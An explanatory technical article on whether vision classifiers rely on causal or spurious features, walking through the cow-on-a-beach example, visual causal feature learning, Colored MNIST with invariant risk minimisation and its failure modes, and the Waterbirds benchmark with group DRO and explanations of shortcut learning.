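# Do vision models learn causal or spurious features? The benchmarks that test it and what they show

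## What it means for a vision model to use a causal feature

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixels and returns a label, such as "cow". Engineers make one by training a neural network, which means giving it labelled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. A network can match the labels without responding to the cow itself. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network that responds to grass will label most of them correctly. The problem will show up only when someone tests it on cows photographed elsewhere.

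In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial tagging service. For cows on a pasture, Clarifai returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, the five tags with the highest confidence were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also taken by the water, was tagged "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the cow on the beach became a standard example in this field, and it is the easiest one for learning the basic terms.

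### Features, shortcuts and shifted data

A feature is any property that a program can compute from an image, such as an outline, a colour or the kind of background. A core feature is a feature of the thing that the label names, so in an image labelled "cow", the cow's outline is a core feature but the grass behind it is not. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data, but not because the feature determines the label. The correlation between grass and the label "cow" is spurious because a cow on concrete is still a cow. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious correlation, so it works on data like the training data and fails when the correlation changes.

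Ordinary training, which specialists call empirical risk minimisation, has no defence against shortcuts. It picks the network f with the smallest average error on the training data,

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th of n images, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer. Any feature that lowers this average will do, whether or not it belongs to the animal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make the point with a thought experiment. Most pictures of cows come from green pastures and most pictures of camels from deserts, so a network can get its training error down by sorting green landscapes from beige ones.

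Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Their remedy starts with data from several environments, each collected under one condition. If 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in the pictures from one country and 90% in the pictures from another, the link between green and "cow" is strong but unstable. Researchers can measure this instability, which suggests that the link is spurious. But a correlation could be stable in every environment that anyone has collected and still have nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

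The usual test of a classifier cannot expose a shortcut. Engineers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test data are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the original data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three get the same high score on an in-distribution test. Telling them apart requires out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from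 the training data. Each such test detects only the rules that stop working under its change, so randomising the size of the shapes would detect reliance on pixel count but not on location.

A drop in accuracy out of distribution does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures of 15 kinds of animal from automatic wildlife cameras. Its error was 19.06% on further pictures from the same cameras and 41.04% at new locations. When they cropped each picture down to the animal, which removed most of the background, the error still more than doubled, from 8.14% to 19.56%. The remaining background may have contributed, but lighting, distance and camera angle also change with the location, and the classifier may have coped badly with those changes.

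Newer models still lose accuracy when an object appears alongside things it is rarely seen with. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted photographs from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, by how often the other objects in the scene normally appear with the object in question. Across modern families of models, scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when the combination was unusual. More data did not close the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion. Larger networks had a smaller gap but did not eliminate it.

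Real photographs of odd combinations may be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated artificial scenes. They tested a classifier built on DINOv3, a network that first learns from unlabelled images. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, fell from 91.3 to 88.6 when four objects that usually appear with the main object were added, and from 92.0 to 48.0 when the four added objects were unusual ones. The amount of clutter was the same in both cases, so the unusual combination is the likely cause of the larger drop. Human raters listed everything they could see in an early version of the scenes. They named the main object 98.3% of the time when it was alone and 97.3% of the time when it was among things that never appear with it in COCO's training images, while the classifier fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

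### The visual cause of a behaviour

The explanation so far has relied on words like "determines" and "because". *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) gives them an exact meaning for images. In its setting, an image I is followed by a behaviour T, such as a neuron firing or staying silent, or a person packing an umbrella or not. Hidden facts about the world, H, produce the image, and some of them may also affect T directly.

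One can group images by P(T | I), the probability of the behaviour when the image occurs naturally, or by P(T | man(I)), the probability of the behaviour after someone has changed the pixels into that image and left H alone. Changing the pixels in this way is an intervention, which sets one thing to a chosen value and leaves the other influences on the outcome as they were. Chalupka and colleagues call the first groups observational classes and the second causal classes. They define the visual cause of T as the variable that records which causal class an image belongs to.

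Whether a feature is causal depends on the outcome, so a causal claim must always name one. A barometer reading predicts the weather very well, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. The same reading may well be a visual cause of whether somebody packs an umbrella.

They work through the idea on images of bars; the numbers that follow are invented. Two hidden fair coins decide what an image contains. If coin H1 is on, the image has a vertical bar, and if coin H2 is on, it has a horizontal bar. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and on coin H1, but not on the vertical bar itself:

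P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4 (if there is a horizontal bar) + 0.4 (if H1 is on).

In observational data, the horizontal and vertical bars predict T equally well. H1 is on in half of the images with a horizontal bar, so P(T = 1) is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7 for those images, compared with 0.3 for images without one. H1 is always on when an image has a vertical bar, and half of those images also have a horizontal bar, so P(T = 1) is again 0.7, compared with 0.3 for images without a vertical bar.

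Drawing in a horizontal bar by hand still raises P(T = 1) from 0.3 to 0.7. Drawing in a vertical bar doesn't affect the coin, so P(T = 1) is 0.5, the average over all images, with or without the bar. The horizontal bar is therefore the visual cause, and the vertical bar is what Chalupka and colleagues call a spurious correlate.

| Bars in the image | P(T = 1) when observed | P(T = 1) when drawn by hand |
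| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vertical only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The two columns differ only in how they weight the hidden coin. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, give the general formulas, which in the present notation are

P(T | I) = Σ P(T | I, h) P(h | I) and P(T | man(I)) = Σ P(T | I, h) P(h),

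with both sums running over the possible hidden states h. An observed vertical bar makes it certain that H1 is on. A drawn one leaves the chance at one half.

Chalupka and colleagues prove in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that, in almost all models of this form, the causal classes are a coarsening of the observational ones. Each causal class consists of whole observational classes, so images with the same P(T | I) also have the same P(T | man(I)). Nobody can run an experiment on every possible image, but this result lets an experimenter manipulate one image from each observational class and apply the finding to the rest of that class. "Almost all" means all but a set of measure zero, made up of models whose probabilities happen to satisfy some exact equation.

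The numbers above are such an exception. The vertical-only and horizontal-only images share an observed value of 0.5, but their values under manipulation are 0.3 and 0.7, so an experimenter who tested only one and assumed the other matched it would be wrong. Raising the horizontal bar's contribution from 0.4 to 0.42 breaks the tie. The observed values become 0.1, 0.5, 0.52 and 0.92, giving four observational classes, which the causal grouping merges into two, as the theorem requires. This helps little in practice, because telling 0.50 from 0.52 takes several thousand observations of each kind of image.

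Chalupka and colleagues got the idea to work on generated images of bars. They trained a network to alter images so that T would change, checked the altered images against the true value of T, and trained the network again on the results. About 40% of the alterations failed at first, and about 6% failed after twenty rounds. The network was then adding and erasing horizontal bars and leaving the vertical ones alone.

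Features are harder to edit separately in photographs than in images of bars. They often share pixels, so changing the average brightness may also alter a shape. An edit counts as an intervention on the visual cause only if it holds the spurious correlate fixed, and Chalupka and colleagues concede that sometimes no such edit exists. They also show that a feature can be a cause and still carry some predictive information that is not causal, because a hidden factor affects both the feature and the behaviour.

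### Causes of the output and causes of the label

With a vision model, T could stand for the model's output or for the true label. The literature often conflates the two, but claims about each need different evidence.

If T is the model's output, the definition fits very well, because the output comes after the image and, in a finished model, depends only on the pixels. An experimenter can paste the cow onto sand, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. The model's reliance on the feature is the size of the change in its output, or in its accuracy over many images. The experimenter has to edit the image because cows usually stand on grass in ordinary photographs, so a network that responds only to grass will still answer "cow" for most pictures that contain a cow's outline.

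Editing one image is not enough to test whether a feature causes a model's output, because the feature's effect can depend on the rest of the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) gives an artificial example in which the first pixel can affect the output only if every other pixel has the value 1. A sensible test therefore averages the effect over many images.

If T is instead the true label, the animal that was in front of the camera, editing the photograph does not change T. So, strictly speaking, no feature of the image is a visual cause of the label, whether it is the cow's outline or the grass. Chalupka and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that T comes after the image and that the image does not represent T.

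Causation mostly runs from the object to its image, so the cow causes the picture of the cow. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) offers some statistical support. It applies an algorithm that learns to infer the direction of causation from data to large collections of images, and reports that the features of objects tend to be anticausal, meaning that the presence of the object causes them. Nobody manipulated the scenes, so the evidence depends on how accurate the algorithm is. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a similar view by argument. They suggest that causation holds between the real things the camera captured, not between pixels, and that a correlation that stays constant across environments is a proxy for causation.

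Much of the literature uses "causal feature" more loosely. In *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) call wool a causal feature of sheep and grassland a non-causal one. The contrast is sound, but wool is an effect of being a sheep, not a cause. In their own causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to the variables they directly affect), the content of the scene causes both the image and the label. In such writing, "causal feature" usually means what "core feature" means above.

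In one sense, the image does cause the label. Most dataset labels come from people who looked at the pictures, and Chalupka and colleagues remark that standard vision datasets are in this sense already causal data. They edited a handwritten 9 until paid online annotators called it a 0. The label comes before the image if it records the digit the writer meant to write, but after the image if it records the digit an annotator read.

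On either reading, editing an image and rerunning the model shows only which features affect the model's output. To find out which features determine the label, researchers have to use knowledge of animals, digits or annotators, or ask people about the edited images. Every experiment on vision models and shortcuts therefore tests whether the features that drive the model's output match those that determine the label.

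Researchers have tried to answer it in several ways:

- Shift the correlation. Train where a feature accompanies the label and test where it does so less often, or where the link reverses, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with coloured digits. Many such studies report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst.
- Put cues in conflict, so that two features of one image point to different labels, and record which label the model returns.
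- Remove a cue by masking, blurring or scrambling it, and measure how much accuracy goes with it.
- Edit the image, changing one property and holding the rest as still as possible. This comes closest to man(I).
- Ask for the causal graph of a scene, which tests whether a model can work out what caused what among the things in the picture.

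## Coloured digits: learning what stays the same across environments

Nobody knows exactly how strongly grass goes with cows, or how well a network could do from the animal alone. Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which they could set both numbers themselves. Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and adds a colour that goes with the label during training and against it in the test. The recipe has three steps:

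1. The image gets a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 0.25, the provisional label flips. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. The digit gets the colour of its final label (green for 0, red for 1), except that with some probability it gets the other colour.

Only the last probability differs between environments. It is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment, so colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases.

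This procedure generates the label from the digit, then the colour from the label. Swapping a 3 for an 8 at the start would therefore change the label, but repainting the finished image would not. This makes shape a causal feature for the true label in a strict sense, whereas the outline of a cow in a photograph cannot be called causal in that sense.

### The shortcut wins on the training data

A classifier using only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, because 25% of the labels are flipped. Using only colour, it would be right 85% of the time on the two training environments pooled in equal parts, but 10% of the time at test.

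A network should combine the two cues by adding their log-odds, because their errors are independent given the label. A cue's log-odds are the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. On the pooled training data, these are ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for colour and ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for shape. When both cues indicate the same label, the total is 2.83 and that label is correct with probability 0.94. When they indicate different labels, colour's log-odds are higher by 0.64, so the network should choose the label indicated by colour, which is correct with probability 0.65.

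The best predictor therefore always chooses the label that the colour indicates. The digit's shape affects only the predictor's confidence, so its accuracy is 85%, the same as if it used colour alone. A network that learns this rule has taken a shortcut, but the shortcut is also a correct solution to the training problem.

The label noise in step 2 causes this. Without it, shape would predict the label every time and colour would add nothing. Colored MNIST therefore cannot explain why networks also take shortcuts when the core feature predicts better, as they do with photographs of birds.

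### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with the dataset, exploits the fact that colour's link to the label changes between environments and shape's does not. It looks for a representation, meaning the vector of numbers that a network computes from an image before its final decision layer, on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. With Φ for the representation, w for the classifier and Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

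minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also be the classifier that minimises Rᵉ on top of Φ in each environment e.

A colour-only representation fails this condition. Its best classifier assigns log-odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the first environment and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. A representation that keeps both colour and shape also fails, because when the two disagree, the best log-odds favour colour by 1.10 in the first environment and 0.29 in the second. Shape alone passes, with log-odds of 1.10 in both. A representation that keeps no information also passes, but its loss is higher, so shape is the better choice.

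Solving this exactly is hard, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier in every environment for every candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1. The network outputs a single score, which they multiply by a dummy classifier w fixed at 1. They then measure how steeply each environment's loss would change if w moved, and minimise

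Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A slope of zero means that the environment has nothing to gain from scaling the score up or down.

Suppose a network relies on colour alone and uses the pooled log-odds of 1.73 as its score. With the usual logistic loss, the slope is about −0.087 in the 90% environment, where the score is too small, and +0.087 in the 80% environment, where it is too large. For a shape-only network with a score of 1.10, both slopes are zero. The penalty squares the slopes, so the colour rule's penalty is only about 0.0075 in each environment before it is multiplied by λ, while its loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.28 lower than the shape rule's. The shape rule therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty only if λ is above about 19. The choice between the two rules depends on λ, and the method does not specify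 its value.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the dataset and averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape-only rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

The 87.4% is higher than any rule based on shape and colour could achieve in general, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than that network's in training and about 50 points higher at test. It still fell by four points when the colours reversed, which suggests that IRM's network relied partly on colour. The greyscale network did better, but someone had to know that colour was the problem in order to remove it, whereas IRM requires only a record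 of which environment each image came from.

Arjovsky and colleagues also claim that invariance is linked to causation, and illustrate this with a regression. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. When both are used to predict Y, their best weights are 0.09 and 0.91 if the noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 if it has a variance of 20. When X₁ is used alone, its best weight is 1 in both cases. More generally, they state that a predictor stays invariant under every permitted intervention if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y. Invariance under every permitted intervention is a strong condition, and a training set contains only a few environments.

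### What the environments have to supply

If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, it would have passed the invariance test as easily as shape, and IRM would have favoured it because it gave a lower loss. Splitting one dataset at random produces this situation, so the strength of the spurious correlation has to differ between environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to shortcuts in text, calls this assumption crucial.

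In another coloured version of MNIST, from *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a greyscale network worked perfectly. This may be because the two labels had no colours in common. If so, colour identified the label equally well in both environments, and IRM would not have penalised its use.

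In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs in a model where each image mixes stable and spurious features, all following bell curves whose centres depend on the label. If the mixing and the representation are both linear, IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. With the same number or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss relies on spurious features.

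Unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose that, for images with the positive label, two spurious features average 1 and 3 in the first environment, and 3 and 1 in the second. For the negative label the signs reverse, and the spread is always the same. Neither feature is stable alone, but their sum averages 4 for positive images in both environments, so one classifier on the sum is optimal in both. In a new environment where the positive averages are −1 and −1, that classifier is usually wrong. A third training environment with positive averages of 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum is unstable, because it averages 2 there, and no other combination of the two features would be stable across all three environments.

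Colored MNIST has two environments and essentially one spurious dimension, so it is an easy case by this count. In photographs, backgrounds, lighting, camera angles and much else can correlate with a label, and nobody has a separate environment for each.

When the representation can be nonlinear, as in any real network, having enough training environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and the ordinary-training solution everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is tiny because almost no training images lie outside that region, and the penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor behaves almost exactly like one trained without IRM. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets nearly everything wrong.

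The proof shows only that such a predictor exists. Training may not find it, and IRM's 66.9% on reversed colours shows that training sometimes finds something much better. Still, the proof means that a low value of the IRM objective does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar data. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in practice when they compared many methods for learning from several environments. On Colored MNIST, most methods failed because their representations were invariant only across the training environments.

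A representation can also pass the test while missing some of the core features. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, prove that a representation containing only some of the causes of the label can be invariant. Such a representation can fail when the missing causes change.

IRM can at best find features with a stable link to the label. It can't establish that they cause the label, because the data would look the same if the label produced the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote their model that second way, and they point out that the features could just as well produce the label.

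### A gap between the idea and the penalty

The IRMv1 penalty is weaker than the original condition. It tests only whether multiplying every score by the same number would lower the loss in an environment, whereas the original condition rules out every possible improvement to the classifier. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that this difference can matter even in the kind of problem Colored MNIST poses.

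They reduced the dataset to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could calculate the best predictors exactly. With the original numbers, the practical condition picks the shape-only rule, as it should. They then let shape be right 90% of the time, and let colour be right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The table gives the loss (half the squared error) of each solution, with the practical condition enforced exactly:

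| Solution | Training, colour right 80% | Training, colour right 75% | Test, colour right 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always answering zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model selected by the practical condition depends on colour even more than one from ordinary training does. Its score is slightly too large when shape and colour agree and too small when they disagree. It still meets the condition because these errors cancel in both environments, so no rescaling of the score would help and the slope is zero.

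Kamath and colleagues show that the same bad solution still scores best however many training environments are added, as long as colour predicts the label correctly more than 72% of the time in each added environment. They also found a version of this failure when they trained real networks on coloured digit images. IRMv1 performed about as well as ordinary training, and its disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

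In this example, only the confidence of the predictions suffers. All three learned solutions always choose the label that the shape indicates, so all three are right on 90% of images in every environment. The example is a counterexample to the claim that the penalty captures invariance, but the problem is less serious if only accuracy matters.

Finite data cause a further problem, because in a real sample shape will never be right exactly 75% of the time in each environment. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by shifting the probabilities by half a percentage point or less. Only a model that always outputs zero then satisfied the exact practical condition. A milder penalty avoids this. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction, had the same problem in training. When the penalty was too strong relative to the loss, the network gave every image the same score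 and its accuracy stayed at 50%. After much tuning, accuracy exceeded 70% in training and 60% at test, but the results could vary a lot with the random seed.

### Choosing the settings

Somebody has to choose λ and the other settings, and on Colored MNIST this choice decides the result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), the paper behind the DomainBed test suite, compares three ways of making it. The accuracies are for the environment with reversed colours:

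| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| A training environment held back | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

In the first row, networks are chosen by their validation score on data like the training data, where a colour rule scores 85% and a shape rule 75%. This selects networks that follow colour, and all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5%. Holding back one environment for validation is no better here. There are only two, so the network trains on one and has no variation between environments to learn from, and following colour also scores higher in the held-back environment.

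The last row uses labelled images with the colours already reversed. Anyone who has those images already knows a good deal about the shift and could simply remove the colour instead. Arjovsky and colleagues had such images when they chose IRM's settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, they chose those settings to maximise the lowest accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, and chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

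That makes the original comparison unfair, but IRM still beat ordinary training by 35 points when both had the same access to test data, so its penalty can lead a network to learn the shape rule. The difficulty is identifying which networks have learned it. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks with random settings on the original dataset, IRMv1 generally had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But the network that scored best on IRMv1's training objective had a notably higher test loss than one that always outputs zero.

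Researchers also dispute why these methods sometimes work. *Understanding Domain Generalization* attributes the success of some of them to robustness against label noise. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise by design, so good results on it may not carry over to data with clean labels.

### Opinion in 2026

Recent work supports the principle of invariance more than it supports the algorithm. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that invariance is a general mark of truth, and uses the regression from X₁ to Y as a case in which looking for invariance recovers the process that generated the data. That holds for this example, but the example is linear and its variables are already separated, whereas an image classifier has to find them among the pixels.

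*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives a reason the penalty may act too late. In its simplified network, a feature's influence β is the product of two weights. The penalty in each environment is proportional to (−cβ + qβ²)², where c reflects how strongly the feature predicts the label there and q how quickly further reliance stops reducing the loss. While the weights are small, the ordinary loss changes with the square of their size and the penalty with the fourth power, so the penalty has little effect on whether the network starts to use colour. It begins to matter once reliance has grown. Its leading term, c²β², is also positive for a perfectly stable feature, so a strong penalty holds back shape along with colour. This fits the collapse to 50% in the reproduction.

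Several researchers now prefer to penalise differences in loss between environments, a method known as risk extrapolation, or V-REx. On Colored MNIST this would also count against colour, whose error is 10% in one environment and 20% in the other, while shape's error is 25% in both. Cheng (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, and *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, both describe V-REx as more stable in practice. But Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative theoretical results to it too. The penalty can also count against the right feature. If annotators made more mistakes in one environment than in the other, shape's error would differ between the two.

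IRM's gains outside constructed datasets have been small. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in where data come from, cites a 2021 case study on language data in which IRM improved little on ordinary training. It adds that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is. Image researchers still use IRMv1 as a baseline for newer methods, as in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026).

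## Birds on swapped backgrounds: Waterbirds

The flipped labels in Colored MNIST make colour a better predictor than shape, but in photographs the core feature is usually the better predictor. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for this more realistic case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The bird always determines the label and the background agrees with it only 95% of the time, but networks trained in the ordinary way still rely on the background.

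Sagawa and colleagues took photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds, a collection that covers 200 species and includes an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and every other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean or lake, or of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird on the wrong kind of background:

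| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of these images correctly, or 95.0%, and would get every bird in the two small groups wrong. A classifier that got only the waterbirds on land wrong would score 98.8%, because that group is 1.2% of the data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. In the test set, they put half of each bird type on land and half on water, so that there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. They weight each group by its share of the training data when they compute average accuracy, so the average is an in-distribution score.

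A land background predicts the type of bird more reliably than the 95% figure suggests, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. In the training set, 98.4% of images with a land background show a landbird, while only 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. A network that relies on the background is therefore likely to do worst on waterbirds on land.

### Training for the worst group

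Ordinary training minimises the average loss, on which 56 images have little effect. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g images in group g.

The algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an image from it, and multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on that image. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 and adjusts the network in proportion to the chosen group's weight. If all four weights are 0.25, the step size is 0.1, and the image drawn is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2, that group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.305, or 0.29 after rescaling, and the other three weights drop to 0.24. If the network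 keeps doing badly on that group, the group's weight keeps growing.

A simpler method draws images from the four groups equally often and leaves it at that. Sagawa and colleagues compared all three methods on a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, which they had started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
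| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points and lowers average accuracy by 3.5. Most of the gain comes from balancing the groups, since sampling them equally gets within 3.4 points of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy.

Reweighting helps much less if the network can memorise the training set. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO reached 100% accuracy on every group in training, so there was hardly any loss left to reweight. On the worst group at test, ordinary training scored 60.0% and group DRO 76.9%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every image. Ordinary training's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% at test, because mistakes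 on a tiny group barely raise the average loss. Group DRO scored 97.5% on its worst group in training and 84.6% at test.

Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and test, with a drop of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

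### Why networks use the weaker cue

Group DRO reduces reliance on the background, but it doesn't explain why models use the background when a rule based on the bird alone would make no errors.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, begin with a case where the shortcut should not appear. They describe each image with two numbers. The core value is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background value is +1 for water and −1 for land. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and labels the image a waterbird if the total is positive. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares) that still gives every training waterbird a total of at least 1 and every training landbird a total of at most −1. Here its core weight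 is 1 and its background weight is 0, however rare the mismatched images are, as long as there is at least one of each kind.

Nagarajan and colleagues identify two things missing from this example, one of which they call geometric skew. Real birds vary in how easy they are to recognise, and a large group is likely to include harder ones than a small group. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier restricted to core features needed larger weights as the training set grew. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more rare, hard images, but do not prove it.

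An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the hardest bird on a matching background has a core value of 1 in the direction of its label, and the hardest of the few birds on a mismatched background has a core value of 3. A core weight of 1 and a background weight of 0 give every training bird a score of at least 1, and the squared weights sum to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 also give every bird a score of at least 1, but their squares sum to only 0.5. The hardest matched bird scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the hardest mismatched bird scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the background as much weight as the bird. At test, a bird with a core value of 1 on a mismatched background scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and any harder bird on such a background gets the wrong label.

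Statistical skew comes from the training process and appears even in the original example, where all birds are equally easy. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. At the start, all images have about the same loss and so about the same influence on the weights. All of them push the core weight up, while 95% push the background weight up and 5% push it down, so the background weight initially grows 0.9 times as fast as the core weight.

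The background weight later stops growing, but the core weight grows so slowly that the imbalance lasts. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the example has an exact solution. After 1,000 units of training time, the core weight is about 6.1 and the background weight 1.5, a background-to-core ratio of 0.24. After a million units, the weights are about 13.0 and 1.5, and the ratio is still 0.11. The model labels all four kinds of image correctly throughout, so statistical skew does no harm here, but it would on images where the bird is hard to make out or the background cue is stronger than in training.

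Nagarajan and colleagues also tested statistical skew in real networks. They made two copies of a set of images, adding a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They trained a control network on equal numbers of both. For the other networks, they duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new hard images, so it creates no geometric skew. The networks trained with duplicates still relied more on the spurious feature than the control did, on digits and small colour photographs.

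Their proofs cover only linear classifiers on tasks where the core feature is as easy to use as the spurious one. Another explanation, known as simplicity bias, is that training favours whichever cue is simpler. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks learned a simpler spurious feature first, which slowed their learning of the core feature. The spurious feature persisted even after they had learned the core one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result in a simplified model of training, where a spurious feature is learned faster early on if it is frequent and strong enough.

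Networks can have an extreme bias toward simple features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group.

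Simplicity less clearly explains the shortcut in Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 73.8% in their version of the usual task. With balanced training data, the figures were 93.2% and 91.9%. If networks used backgrounds because backgrounds are simpler, the reversed task should have been much easier. Explanations based on geometric and statistical skew predict a shortcut in both directions, because either cue can be the spurious one that agrees with the label in 95% of images. Pretraining on ImageNet may also have made both cues easy to use.

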